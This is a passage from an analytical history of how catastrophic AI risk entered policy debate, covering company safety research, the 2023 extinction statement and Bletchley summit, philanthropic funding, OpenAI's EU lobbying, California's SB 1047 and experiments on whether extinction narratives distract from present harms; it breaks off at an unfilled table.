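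Young and colleagues praise an earlier alternative, the 2020 Resistance AI workshop. Its organisers wanted to examine how AI concentrated power in governments and companies at the expense of marginalised communities. The workshop was only partly independent, because it took place within NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference with many company sponsors.

At both events, the organisers' priorities explain the agenda better than sponsorship does. Suresh Venkatasubramanian had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and the 2023 workshop used it as a starting point. The organisers had removed most of the company presence but had invited people with little interest in superintelligence. A workshop that excluded companies but included researchers from both communities would better test whether sponsorship affects the agenda.

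### Companies as publishers of safety research

Companies have also become leading publishers of research on AI safety. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared generative AI papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with those from six American universities. They covered January 2020 to March 2025 and divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. The companies had 30% of the papers but 60% of the citations. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities.

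The companies devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability, and the universities 12%. The companies' most influential work was on alignment, which aims to make models behave as intended, and on testing, mostly before release. Research on ethics and bias was much more prominent at the universities. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with a set of high-risk areas that included medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

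Strauss and colleagues attribute this pattern partly to commercial incentives and partly to ideas about existential risk, which they think draw attention to the model itself and away from how people use it. So by 2025 some critics were complaining that company research neglected present-day harms in favour of more speculative ones. One would expect nearly the opposite if companies had consistently tried to draw attention away from catastrophic risk.

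The figures don't directly measure concern about catastrophe, because alignment research also makes chatbots more useful and easier to sell. The researchers used an OpenAI model to sort the papers, and their data left out one of OpenAI's most cited papers on alignment, so they may have underestimated the companies' influence. The study starts in 2020, too late to show what companies wanted to discuss when the OECD and the EU's expert group were writing their principles.

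The study also gives a more recent example of the dependence that Whittaker described. Companies hold the records of how people use their models and what goes wrong, and outside researchers see few of them. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving approved researchers access to these records, with legal protection for both companies and researchers.

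## 2023: how catastrophic risk reached the Bletchley Park summit

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4, a considerably more capable model, on 14 March 2023. Less than eight months later, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Companies stayed involved in AI policy during those months, and their executives met prime ministers and senators.

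### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

ChatGPT let millions of people try a general-purpose language model. Perrigo wrote in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023) that the chatbot's popularity revived a "formerly-niche school of thought" that AI could threaten humanity's existence. GPT-4 then passed a simulated bar exam with a score that OpenAI put around the top 10% of test takers. The White House's 2016 judgement that AGI was at least decades away now looked much less secure.

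On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation, and also raised concerns about propaganda and job losses. Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio signed the letter. No major laboratory paused, and many people in industry dismissed the idea as unenforceable, according to Perrigo. Company leaders had readily signed the same institute's Asilomar principles six years earlier, but a pause would have required them to give something up.

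Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, announced on 1 May that he had left Google. He no longer thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, which he thought had behaved responsibly.

Hinton's explanation is rare direct evidence for the rule of anticipated reactions. By his account, Google had not silenced him, but he still felt he had to consider its interests. Other company researchers may have been similarly careful. However, Hinton had only recently changed his mind, so working for Google does not explain why he gave no such warnings in 2018.

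In May 2023 Bengio published an essay on how rogue AI might arise. His change of emphasis is better evidence than Hinton's that expert opinion was changing, because Bengio stayed at the University of Montreal throughout and had already been advising governments through the Global Partnership on AI.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of the three best-known AGI developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021.

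Eric Horvitz of Microsoft signed too, although public anxiety about AI had been one of his reasons for starting the Partnership on AI. Meta's LeCun did not sign, so the industry still had no common position. The statement was even easier to support than the Asilomar principles, because it contained no request for a law, a pause or money.

### Governments respond

Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May, two weeks before the extinction statement. He called for regulation to prevent AI from causing "significant harm to the world", according to Verdict. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, was leading Congress's work on AI. He read out Altman's earlier view that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs.

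In July the same subcommittee heard from Amodei, Bengio and Russell. Amodei focused on misuse, particularly AI help with biological weapons. An article in PoliticsHome later cited his warning that powerful systems "could be misused on a grand scale" as an argument for holding the British summit.

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street on 24 May. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to their joint statement (UK government, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*, 2023). The three chief executives also agreed to work with a new government taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding.

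*Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (Perrigo, 2025) gives a fuller account of the meeting, based on two people with knowledge of it. After a polite discussion of economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed a worrying declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The extinction statement was not made public until six days later, so either Sunak had heard about it in advance or the sources misremembered part of the conversation. In their account, Sunak was the one who raised the risks, but he did so because of a statement the executives had already signed.

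Sunak made the same connection in public on 12 June, when he told a technology conference that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning about the most extreme risks. He also announced that the three companies would give the government "early or priority access" to their models. Perrigo reports that, in the negotiations that followed, officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, which are a company's most valuable property. The companies had been willing to discuss existential threats with Sunak, but they refused to hand over the weights, and the government dropped the request.

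In Washington, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" between September and December. Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other technology executives attended the first, along with union and civil rights leaders. Lazzaro (2023) noted in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that critics objected to senators seeking advice largely from executives who stood to profit. Executives were therefore well placed to influence what senators heard, but Schumer did not take up "doomsday scenarios" as a subject of their own until the last day of the series, after forums on topics such as jobs, elections and privacy.

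The first forum took place on 13 September. That day, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual speech to the European Parliament and proposed an international panel of experts on AI, like the one on climate change. Four years earlier, the Commission's expert group had moved superintelligence into a footnote.

### How the British government chose the subject

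Sunak announced in June that Britain would hold a global summit on AI safety. He appointed the diplomat Jonathan Black and the technology investor Matt Clifford as his representatives to prepare it. They began talks with other countries and leading AI companies, while the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, held a round table with civil society groups.

The UK government set out its plans for the summit in *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023). Delegates would focus on "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models, and on two kinds of risk: misuse, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of control over advanced systems that people would want aligned with their intentions.

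Officials said the summit left out bias, misinformation and mass automation to avoid duplicating the work of the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI and the G7, which were already addressing AI risks outside the summit's scope. The earlier bodies' focus on present-day harms had thus become a reason for the summit to cover different risks.

Britain also had a diplomatic motive. PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government's AI Safety Summit* reported that the EU and the United States had already begun to shape regulation, and that officials saw frontier risks as a gap Britain could fill. An EU official told reporters that the field was "a bit of a crowded space" and that the G7's work might have been enough. A summit on algorithmic bias would have had even more competition.

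Companies had some influence on the vocabulary. In July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. They defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, objected that this definition was a moving target and would exclude existing models from regulation. In September the government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce.

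But the government, which had borrowed the term from the industry, defined it to cover models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones of the day. The word "match" made the definition less convenient for the companies because it brought in GPT-4 and its competitors, which their own definition left out.

Clifford, one of the two main organisers, had a personal tie to AI companies. DeepMind's founders, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had invested in his firm, Entrepreneur First, according to *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) by the campaign group The Citizens. This does not show that they used the connection to choose the summit's subject, and Sunak had already shown his own interest in it.

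The summit's scope widened over the summer. Michael Birtwhistle, also of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told PoliticsHome that the first proposal was very much about existential risk and biosecurity, and that feedback led the government to add risks such as large-scale misinformation. The trade association techUK co-hosted one of the four official preparatory events in October, and three national institutions for research and scholarship co-hosted the others.

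### Three papers, eight round tables and a declaration

The UK government published three background papers before the summit. One drew partly on intelligence assessments and covered security risks up to 2025. Another, from the Government Office for Science, described scenarios for 2030. The main paper covered the capabilities of frontier AI, societal harms, misuse and loss of control, according to the government's announcement.

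The UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) lists the eight experts who reviewed the main paper. They included Bengio and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, but also Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist well known for doubting predictions of extinction. Three of the eight worked for AI companies or their research laboratories: William Isaac at Google DeepMind, Irene Solaiman at Hugging Face and Sara Hooker at Cohere for AI. The panel only commented on the paper, which was not official policy.

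On the first day, delegates split into eight round tables. Four covered risks: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the effects of frontier AI on society. The other four covered what developers, governments, international bodies and scientists should do. The chairs' summaries from the UK government include a warning that nobody can withdraw an openly released model once it turns out to be dangerous. In the session on loss of control, participants thought existing systems were fairly easy to control because people had to prompt them, but that this might change.

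Suleyman, by then head of the start-up Inflection AI, took a similar view outside the sessions. He told reporters that there was no evidence of significant catastrophic harm from models of GPT-4's size, but that the industry might have to consider a pause within about five years. The chair's overall statement, also from the UK government, describes misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as particularly pressing, and reports substantive discussion of wider effects on society.

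Countries agreed the joint text before the round tables began. Two weeks earlier, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) had reported that Sunak wanted other governments to accept the phrase "catastrophic harm". *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) uses very similar wording, referring to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. It also mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

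These phrases come in the fourth paragraph. The first is about AI's benefits, and the second and third cover its everyday uses, human rights, fairness, bias and privacy, which the signatories call "critically important". The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear. Governments also agreed to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. They said frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety but created no legal duty. The most specific commitments were to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to meet again.

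Even so, China, the United States and the EU had all endorsed a text about catastrophic risk and control. The declaration was much less explicit than the 2016 White House report but more important, because governments had negotiated it with each other and made the subject a reason to meet again.

On the second day, Sunak met with leaders from ten countries and the EU, along with ten companies, to discuss testing models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. It does not name China or any civil society group. Sunak also made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute and asked Bengio to lead the scientific report. He finished with a public conversation with Musk. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* calls this conversation a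 representative conclusion because it also emphasized long-term risks.

### Counting the guests

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) lists 120 organisations and governments, not counting Britain as host. Some of its classifications are debatable, as they were in the studies of AI principles, and sorting the attendees by what they do gives slightly different totals.

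| Sector | Government's headings | After reclassifying five organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | 47 |
| Industry and related organisations | 40 | 38 |
| Governments | 27 | 27 |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | 8 |

The second count removes three organisations from industry: the non-profit research groups Apollo Research and EleutherAI, and the Omidyar Group, which combines philanthropy with investment. It adds Cohere for AI to industry because a company ran it, and classifies the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights as a multilateral body. The Frontier Model Forum and techUK remain in industry because they represent companies. The Partnership on AI remains in civil society, although companies founded it.

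Industry made up 33% of the list by the government's count and 32% by the other count. Adding Cohere for AI, the Partnership on AI and Abu Dhabi's state-backed Technology Innovation Institute to the 40 that the government counted as industry would raise the share only to 36%. Companies and their associations had held between 44% and 50% of the seats in the EU expert group, which cut its section on long-term risks. The direction of the difference fits the company-influence explanation, but two meetings four years apart are very weak evidence of a cause.

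Half of the 40 industry organisations on the summit's attendee list had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) praises the inclusion of governments from Africa, Asia and Latin America but calls those regions' other representation "middling at best", pointing to the many European and American names on the list. The list names only organisations, so it does not show how many people each one sent or how long they spoke.

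The 46 academic and civil society organisations on the list are more evenly balanced than either side's complaints suggest. Seven focus on extreme risks from AI or give large sums to reduce them, including the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Six are best known for work on rights, openness and present-day harms, including the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Most of the rest are universities, academies and think tanks, which employ people from both camps. The list includes no trade unions.

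### The open letter and the government's answer

On 30 October, more than 100 organisations and experts published an open letter to Sunak, coordinated by the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for public influence over data and AI. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists signatories including Amnesty International and the main American and European trade union federations. Access Now, which had left the Partnership on AI three years earlier, also signed, as did two organisations with seats at the summit, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute.

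They objected that the people most affected by AI had little voice, while "a handful of big tech companies" gained influence. They also called the event "overly focused on speculation" about remote risks from systems that the same corporations were building, and wanted it to address workers fired by algorithms, people unfairly profiled by lenders, and biometric surveillance.

After countries had signed the declaration, eleven organisations that attended the summit made similar criticisms in a second letter, according to Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who signed the letter, worried that a narrow focus on long-term safety would distract from AI's existing effects on people's rights. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told Perrigo there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation".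 But Kak also thought organisers had added nearer-term risks late in the process, and welcomed the change.

Some people worried about extinction had the opposite complaint, that the risk was getting too little attention. *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit*, written for readers interested in AI safety, calls the mention of existential risk "limited" and urges the government to acknowledge such risks publicly.

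The government mostly answered critics through its speeches and planning documents. It had already explained in its introduction to the summit that other forums were dealing with the wider risks. Sunak defended the summit's focus in a speech on 26 October, which Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* quotes. He said that existential risk was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", but that the consequences would be extremely serious if it materialised. He also promised not to rush to regulate. Ministers later told the UK Parliament that working on frontier risks did not rule out working on existing ones.

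This is a reasonable reply on the choice of subject. A two-day meeting can specialise, and five of the bodies described in earlier sections had spent years on discrimination and human rights without mentioning extinction. It is a weaker reply to the complaint about participation. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported Clifford's explanation that a small venue and the need for a focused discussion limited the summit to about 100 people. That explains why the guest list was short, but not why it included 40 industry entries and no union. The choice of guests also affected what the government could expect from the meeting, since Sunak wanted companies to agree to testing, and only companies could give him access to their models.

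The critics saw the subject itself as a sign of company power. The claim that companies promoted extreme risks to distract politicians from regulation is separate and needs evidence about what the companies wanted.

### Philanthropists as sponsors

Charitable donors had paid for much of the work on catastrophic risk since Asilomar. The largest, Open Philanthropy, had helped sponsor that conference and had given grants to the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement. Open Philanthropy was also connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists give high priority to preventing human extinction.

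In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Lazzaro's summary, some worked for Blumenthal and for the three senators closest to Schumer on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Blumenthal's fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Others worked in the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies sooner.

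The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that had started about a year earlier with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon trained people with technical knowledge, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and helped them find one- or two-year placements. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes its purpose as closing the gap between policymaking and new technology, which is plausible because Congress has few people with such knowledge. A funder could also favour technical experts partly because it expected them to share its concerns.

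Paying an official's salary is more direct support than putting a logo on a conference programme. A fellow can help choose witnesses, draft questions and decide which briefing a senator reads, without anyone outside the office noticing. By the standard this inquiry applies to companies, donors therefore had a clear opportunity for influence. Evidence that they used it is harder to find. Blumenthal supported licences for advanced AI, for example, but Altman had publicly proposed licensing to him in May, so the idea need not have come from a fellow.

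The sums were also small by industry standards. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million lobbying the federal government in 2022, about 24 times Horizon's initial grant. This comparison gives only a rough sense of scale, because their lobbying covered taxes, competition and much else, and Open Philanthropy had many other AI grants.

British journalists reported on individual advisers. Christiano joined the government's taskforce and ran the Alignment Research Center, one of its partners for the summit. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) reported that he had worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and that he was living at the time with Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky later advised Christiano's centre. The science ministry did not respond when Byline Times asked whether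 Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy had not hidden these relationships. Its notice of the OpenAI grant has a section on relationship disclosures, which The Citizens cites. But the network was still not independent of industry, because the same grantmaker had funded an AGI developer, an employee of that developer and a body that was helping government to assess such developers.

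David Sacks, an investor advising President Trump on AI, repeated the accusation in 2025, when he claimed that Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" had paid for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. As evidence he cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. This comparison does not isolate the effect of donations, because the two countries also differ in their media, economies and politics. A reply to such criticism, printed in Fortune (2025), described the funding as "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and help realise its benefits.

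### Which cause fits the dates?

The arrival of new capabilities is the explanation that best fits the timing. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came before the pause letter, Hinton's resignation, the extinction statement and Sunak's interest, while the main arguments about loss of control had changed little since 2016. But capabilities alone cannot explain why politicians chose catastrophic risk over other risks. The same models could have led to a summit about jobs or disinformation. Most respondents to the OECD's small survey of delegates that December still named disinformation as a main risk.

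Scientists helped direct attention to catastrophe, although the views of the field as a whole seem to have changed less than those of its most famous members. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Each time, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly, with human extinction as an example. But in 2023 respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 in the previous year's survey.

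These surveys count against the view that expert opinion kept the risk out of earlier texts. If a typical researcher in 2016 put the chance of disaster at one in 20, a government following expert opinion had reason to discuss it. Fewer than a quarter of the researchers contacted replied to each survey, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. Still, politicians before 2023 were probably hearing from professional societies and well-known sceptics, whose confidence the wider field did not share.

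Company advocacy mattered in 2023, since Sunak cited warnings from the people building AI. But Hassabis had discussed superintelligence at Asilomar in 2017 and OpenAI had published its charter on AGI in 2018, when international bodies were leaving the subject off their agendas. The companies' position had not changed by 2023, but ChatGPT had given their executives a much larger audience for it. Industry had also kept its place in policymaking, which suggests that its presence was not what had kept the risk off the agenda.

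Philanthropic funding also started too early to explain why catastrophic risk reached the summit agenda in 2023. Donors had supported research, institutes and conferences for years with little effect on international texts. Their money probably mattered more once politicians became interested, because it had paid for people who could draft a statement within weeks or join a taskforce, and few other organisations had staff who had studied loss of control over AI.

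Sunak's own priorities best explain why catastrophic risk came first on the programme at Bletchley, but not why it appeared elsewhere at the same time. On 30 October, two days before the summit, the G7 published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Its list of risks to look for included chemical and biological weapons and models that copy themselves. Japan had led the G7 process, which had different organisers and a much broader agenda than the summit.

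## 2023–2024: the argument that companies promoted extreme risks

Contrary to the suppression thesis, many critics of the AI industry argue that AI developers themselves brought up human extinction to avoid rules on present-day harms, make their products look powerful and burden smaller rivals with regulation. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* along these lines, which criticized "fearmongering narratives about existential risks".

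If these critics are right, companies had little reason to keep catastrophic risk off earlier agendas, unless their interests changed around 2023.

### The case against the companies

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that monitors automated decision-making, published one of the most forceful versions of this argument. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with a December 1953 meeting at a New York hotel, where cigarette executives decided to respond to evidence about smoking by asking for more research. Other industries later copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead draw attention to a future danger from their own product. Even nuclear energy companies, whose reactors can cause real catastrophes, always played that danger down.

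The evidence is a sequence of events. Elon Musk and other executives signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, but none of them paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The EU was negotiating the AI Act at the time, and politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. In September, Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement in a speech and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril also cites a precedent, claiming that Musk promoted the "hyperloop", a transport system that existed only in theory, to block a high-speed railway in California.

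Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, explain what companies could gain. Their paper, which first appeared in 2023, tries to reconcile people who worry about present-day harms with people who worry about extinction, so it is not simply an attack on the industry. They list several benefits to companies of talking about existential risk:

- It suggests that their technology is sophisticated, which helps with publicity, recruitment and investment.
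- It lets a small group of executives dominate policy discussions by claiming that only they can manage the danger.
- It can lead to burdensome rules that large companies can afford and new competitors cannot.
- It lets companies call for regulation while avoiding rules on products that pose no existential threat, and keeps attention away from copyright and surveillance.

Academics and campaigners who talk about extinction can therefore serve corporate interests without meaning to. The paper is not entirely consistent about this, because it also lists whether companies benefit from attention to existential risk as a disputed question.

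These critics make claims about motive, effect and timing, and each could be true without the others. For example, a chief executive who sincerely fears that AI will cause human extinction can still distract legislators by talking about it, and a cynical campaign might not change what legislators do.

### Did the strategy begin in 2023?

Kayser-Bril claims that policymakers thought only of proven risks until a few years ago, and supports this by saying that documents from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 never mention societal collapse among the risks of AI.

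The American half of this claim is wrong if it refers to the best-known document of that year. In its October 2016 report, the National Science and Technology Council described superintelligent machines that could leave humans "extinct at worst". Kayser-Bril does not name a document and may have meant another. The article is right that the risk had little effect on American policy in 2016, since the council decided it shouldn't. But officials already knew about the danger, so companies did not introduce it to them in 2023.

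The proposed motive, to distract from regulation, is also less convincing because the warnings began before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Company leaders signed the Asilomar principles in 2017, and OpenAI published its charter on AGI in 2018. The prospect of regulation could still explain why executives spoke out more in 2023, but so could the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which came at about the same time.

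Kayser-Bril suggests that executives might have agreed on the strategy at a secret meeting in spring 2023, but thinks it more likely that they simply noticed how well the story worked. The tobacco comparison is weak here because the article cites no internal AI company records like those that litigation exposed in the tobacco industry.

### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

When internal records are unavailable, lobbying is some of the best evidence of what companies wanted. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) used freedom-of-information requests to obtain records of OpenAI's contacts with the European Commission.

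The dispute was about which systems the AI Act should classify as "high risk", a category with strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. In June 2022 three OpenAI employees told Commission officials they worried the category would include general-purpose systems. In September the company sent a seven-page paper in which it argued that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although customers might put it to high-risk uses. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for the strictest duties to fall on companies that apply AI to a risky task rather than those that build general-purpose models.

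In the paper, OpenAI asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have classified systems as high risk if their text or images could pass as human work. It also asked for exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions. Finally, it wanted to be able to update its systems for safety reasons without waiting for a lengthy official assessment.

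OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 did not include the amendment or treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. It gave makers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosures about copyrighted training data. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo that "they got what they asked for". The company responded that it had commented at policymakers' request and supported the EU's aim of safe AI.

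These records support the critics' claim that companies called for regulation in public while resisting it in private. In May and June 2023, Sam Altman told audiences around the world that AI needed global rules. In May he also said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he then withdrew the threat.

However, the records do not show OpenAI using the risk of extinction to persuade officials. In Perrigo's account, the company told them that its products were useful, that its safeguards were "industry-leading" and that the proposed categories were too broad. A Commission source recalled that in June 2022 OpenAI expressed the usual fear of "overregulation". OpenAI sent its paper six months before the pause letter and eight months before the extinction statement, so it could hardly have relied on the public alarm of 2023, although that alarm may have helped it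 later.

### California's SB 1047

The AI Act mostly addressed present-day harms, so companies could be expected to resist it whether or not they were sincere about extinction. A better test of their sincerity came in 2024, when the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm. It would have applied mainly to models costing more than $100 million to train. According to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*, developers would have had to make sure they could shut their systems down, take "reasonable care" to prevent a catastrophe, and send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance. Companies that broke these rules could have faced lawsuits and civil penalties.

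If large developers talked about catastrophe to burden smaller rivals, they should have wanted a law close to this one. It covered the danger they had described and largely spared companies that could not afford the biggest models.

Most of the industry opposed the bill. OpenAI (2024) did so in a letter to Wiener on 21 August, which began by recalling the company's founding goal of safe AGI. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the United States needed a clear federal framework and that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Congress had passed no such framework, so leaving the matter to the federal government would have meant no binding rules for the time being.

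The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that SB 1047 would hinder investment and weaken America's global lead in technology. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had told the White House in 2016 that fears of rogue AI came from misunderstanding the technology. It was more diplomatic in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), accepting that government had a role in mitigating AI's risks but calling the bill premature.

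Two well-known industry figures supported the bill despite opposition from others in the industry. After Wiener made many of the amendments Anthropic had requested, Dario Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk also said that California should probably pass it. Their support is consistent with sincere concern, but also with a plan to burden competitors, because both ran companies that could afford to comply.

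Former OpenAI employees also warned Newsom and legislative leaders, in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), that companies racing to build AGI might create systems capable of unprecedented cyberattacks or of helping to make biological weapons. They wrote that they had joined OpenAI to make its systems safe. This is some evidence that people inside the company took the danger seriously, whatever its executives wanted from legislators.

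Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The companies' positions on it are strong evidence against the claim that the industry as a whole promoted catastrophic risk to get burdensome rules. They fit better with the accusation that companies wanted to appear worried about catastrophe without having a law to prevent it. OpenAI's behaviour is consistent with that accusation, but also with the simpler explanation that its leaders believed the risk was real and, like most executives, disliked regulation written by others.

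### Did legislators stop working on present-day harms?

The claim about effect does not depend on what companies wanted. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it as a formal argument. One premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. Technology executives dominate policy discussions while advocating self-regulation.
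3. Companies frame public debate around future risks.
4. Political leaders focus their bills on possible future AI.

The other premise is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today. For each effect, the paper examines whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he has a stake in the dispute.

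Their reply on investment is convincing. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT more simply explains both the money and the alarm. They also point out that technology executives dominate policy discussions in many fields because of their companies' wealth, usually while playing down risks. Promoting fear would be a dangerous strategy for a company, because frightened politicians might regulate it sooner. SB 1047 is a good example, even though it failed.

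The reply on how companies frame debate is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues cite Google's decision to take its Gemini image generator offline, after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, as evidence that companies care about immediate harms. But a company can respond to an embarrassing product failure and still tell legislators to concentrate on the distant future.

Their reconstruction also makes the argument easier to refute than it needs to be. As they state it, the first premise is false if any one of the four effects is missing. A critic could instead argue that any one effect would be enough to distract legislators, and a refutation would then have to address all four.

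Legislation is more informative, and it counts against the critics' claim. In California, Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risks. He argued that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that could be just as disruptive. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued two days before the Bletchley summit, covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as dangers from the most powerful models.

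The EU also has both kinds of rules. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates high-risk uses such as hiring and lending, and places duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". As Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note in *Unmitigated?*, the EU has since deferred the high-risk rules until December 2027 or later, while developers of the most powerful models must already report serious incidents. This difference might suggest that concern about extreme risks drew attention away from the high-risk uses, but the deferral came long after the alarm of 2023, and companies had been asking for lighter rules since before that alarm began.

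Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing biased material from training data, for example, might do little to prevent an existential catastrophe, so money spent on one problem might not help with the other. Legislators and their staff also have limited time, and counting the laws they passed cannot show which others they would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction.

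### Experiments on public concern

Stories about extinction might also make people care less about other harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

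The table shows how reading about existential threats changed average ratings compared with the control group. Capability was rated from 1 to 5, and impact and likelihood from 1 to 10.

| Study | Participants | Capability to cause existential risks | Capability to cause immediate harms | Impact of immediate harms | Likelihood of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
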